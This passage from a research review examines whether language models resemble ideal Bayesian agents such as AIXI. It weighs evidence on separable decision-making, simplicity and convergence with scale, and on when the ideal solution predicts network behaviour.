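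### Three assumptions about ideal agents

Critics of early research on ideal agents say it assumed three things: that a system's decision-making can be separated from its knowledge of the world, that the decision-making is much simpler than the knowledge, and that the decision-making approaches the ideal as systems improve. All three are true of AIXI by design, but the critics argue that none is true of language models.

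The evidence is mixed on whether decision-making can be separated from knowledge. Balcells and colleagues replaced a model's belief state, and the rest of the model turned the new one into a prediction, so forming a belief and predicting from it are at least partly separate. But predicting the next letter involves no goals or choice of actions, and nobody has removed the decision-making part of a language model and connected it to different knowledge. The failure with renamed symbols is evidence against a clean division, since a general procedure for weighing evidence would work whatever the symbols were. Designers can build the division in, as they did with V-JEPA 2's planner, but training doesn't seem to produce it reliably.

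The assumption that decision-making is simpler than knowledge is harder to test, because nobody can yet measure the two separately in a language model. The ideal rules for a coin and for the task with 20 symbols each fit on one line, but the transformer that learned the 20-symbol task had 2.7 million weights. A simple ideal rule therefore doesn't guarantee a readable implementation, although the number of weights doesn't measure how complicated the transformer's procedure was, because it may not have needed them all.

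Whether systems get closer to the ideal as they improve appears to depend on the kind of improvement. Larger networks did better in the experiments with random programs, and the larger Qwen model was closer to the Bayesian prediction than the smaller one. But making networks 112 times larger didn't help with renamed symbols. In the coin tests by Falck and colleagues, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the largest GPT-3, although GPT-4 was the most capable of the three. The researchers suggest this may be because developers had trained the newer models to follow instructions. A model trained to give answers people like is no longer trained only to predict, so there is less reason to expect it to approach the ideal predictor.

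Dalal and colleagues also gave their tasks to leading language models. The models favoured the right kind of rule as evidence accumulated, but their probabilities were about 55 times further from the ideal than those of the small network trained for the task. This figure is rough because the researchers could see only some of the language models' probabilities. All these results concern prediction, so they are at best indirect evidence about how an advanced system would choose its actions.

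### When the ideal predicts behaviour

The ideal solution is useful for predicting how a network will behave when training rewards accurate prediction, new data resemble the training data, and the architecture can carry out the calculation. Under these conditions, a theorist can predict what a network will compute before it is trained, which few other theories of neural networks allow. Shai and colleagues, for example, calculated a fractal in advance and then found it inside a network.

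When a chatbot answers an unusual question, at least one of these conditions usually fails, and the ideal solution then serves as a standard for measuring the model's errors. That standard can still be exact for simple tasks, such as predicting coin flips or learning a simple rule. For most questions people ask a chatbot, nobody can calculate the Bayesian answer, so researchers can check only whether the model's probabilities are consistent with one another.
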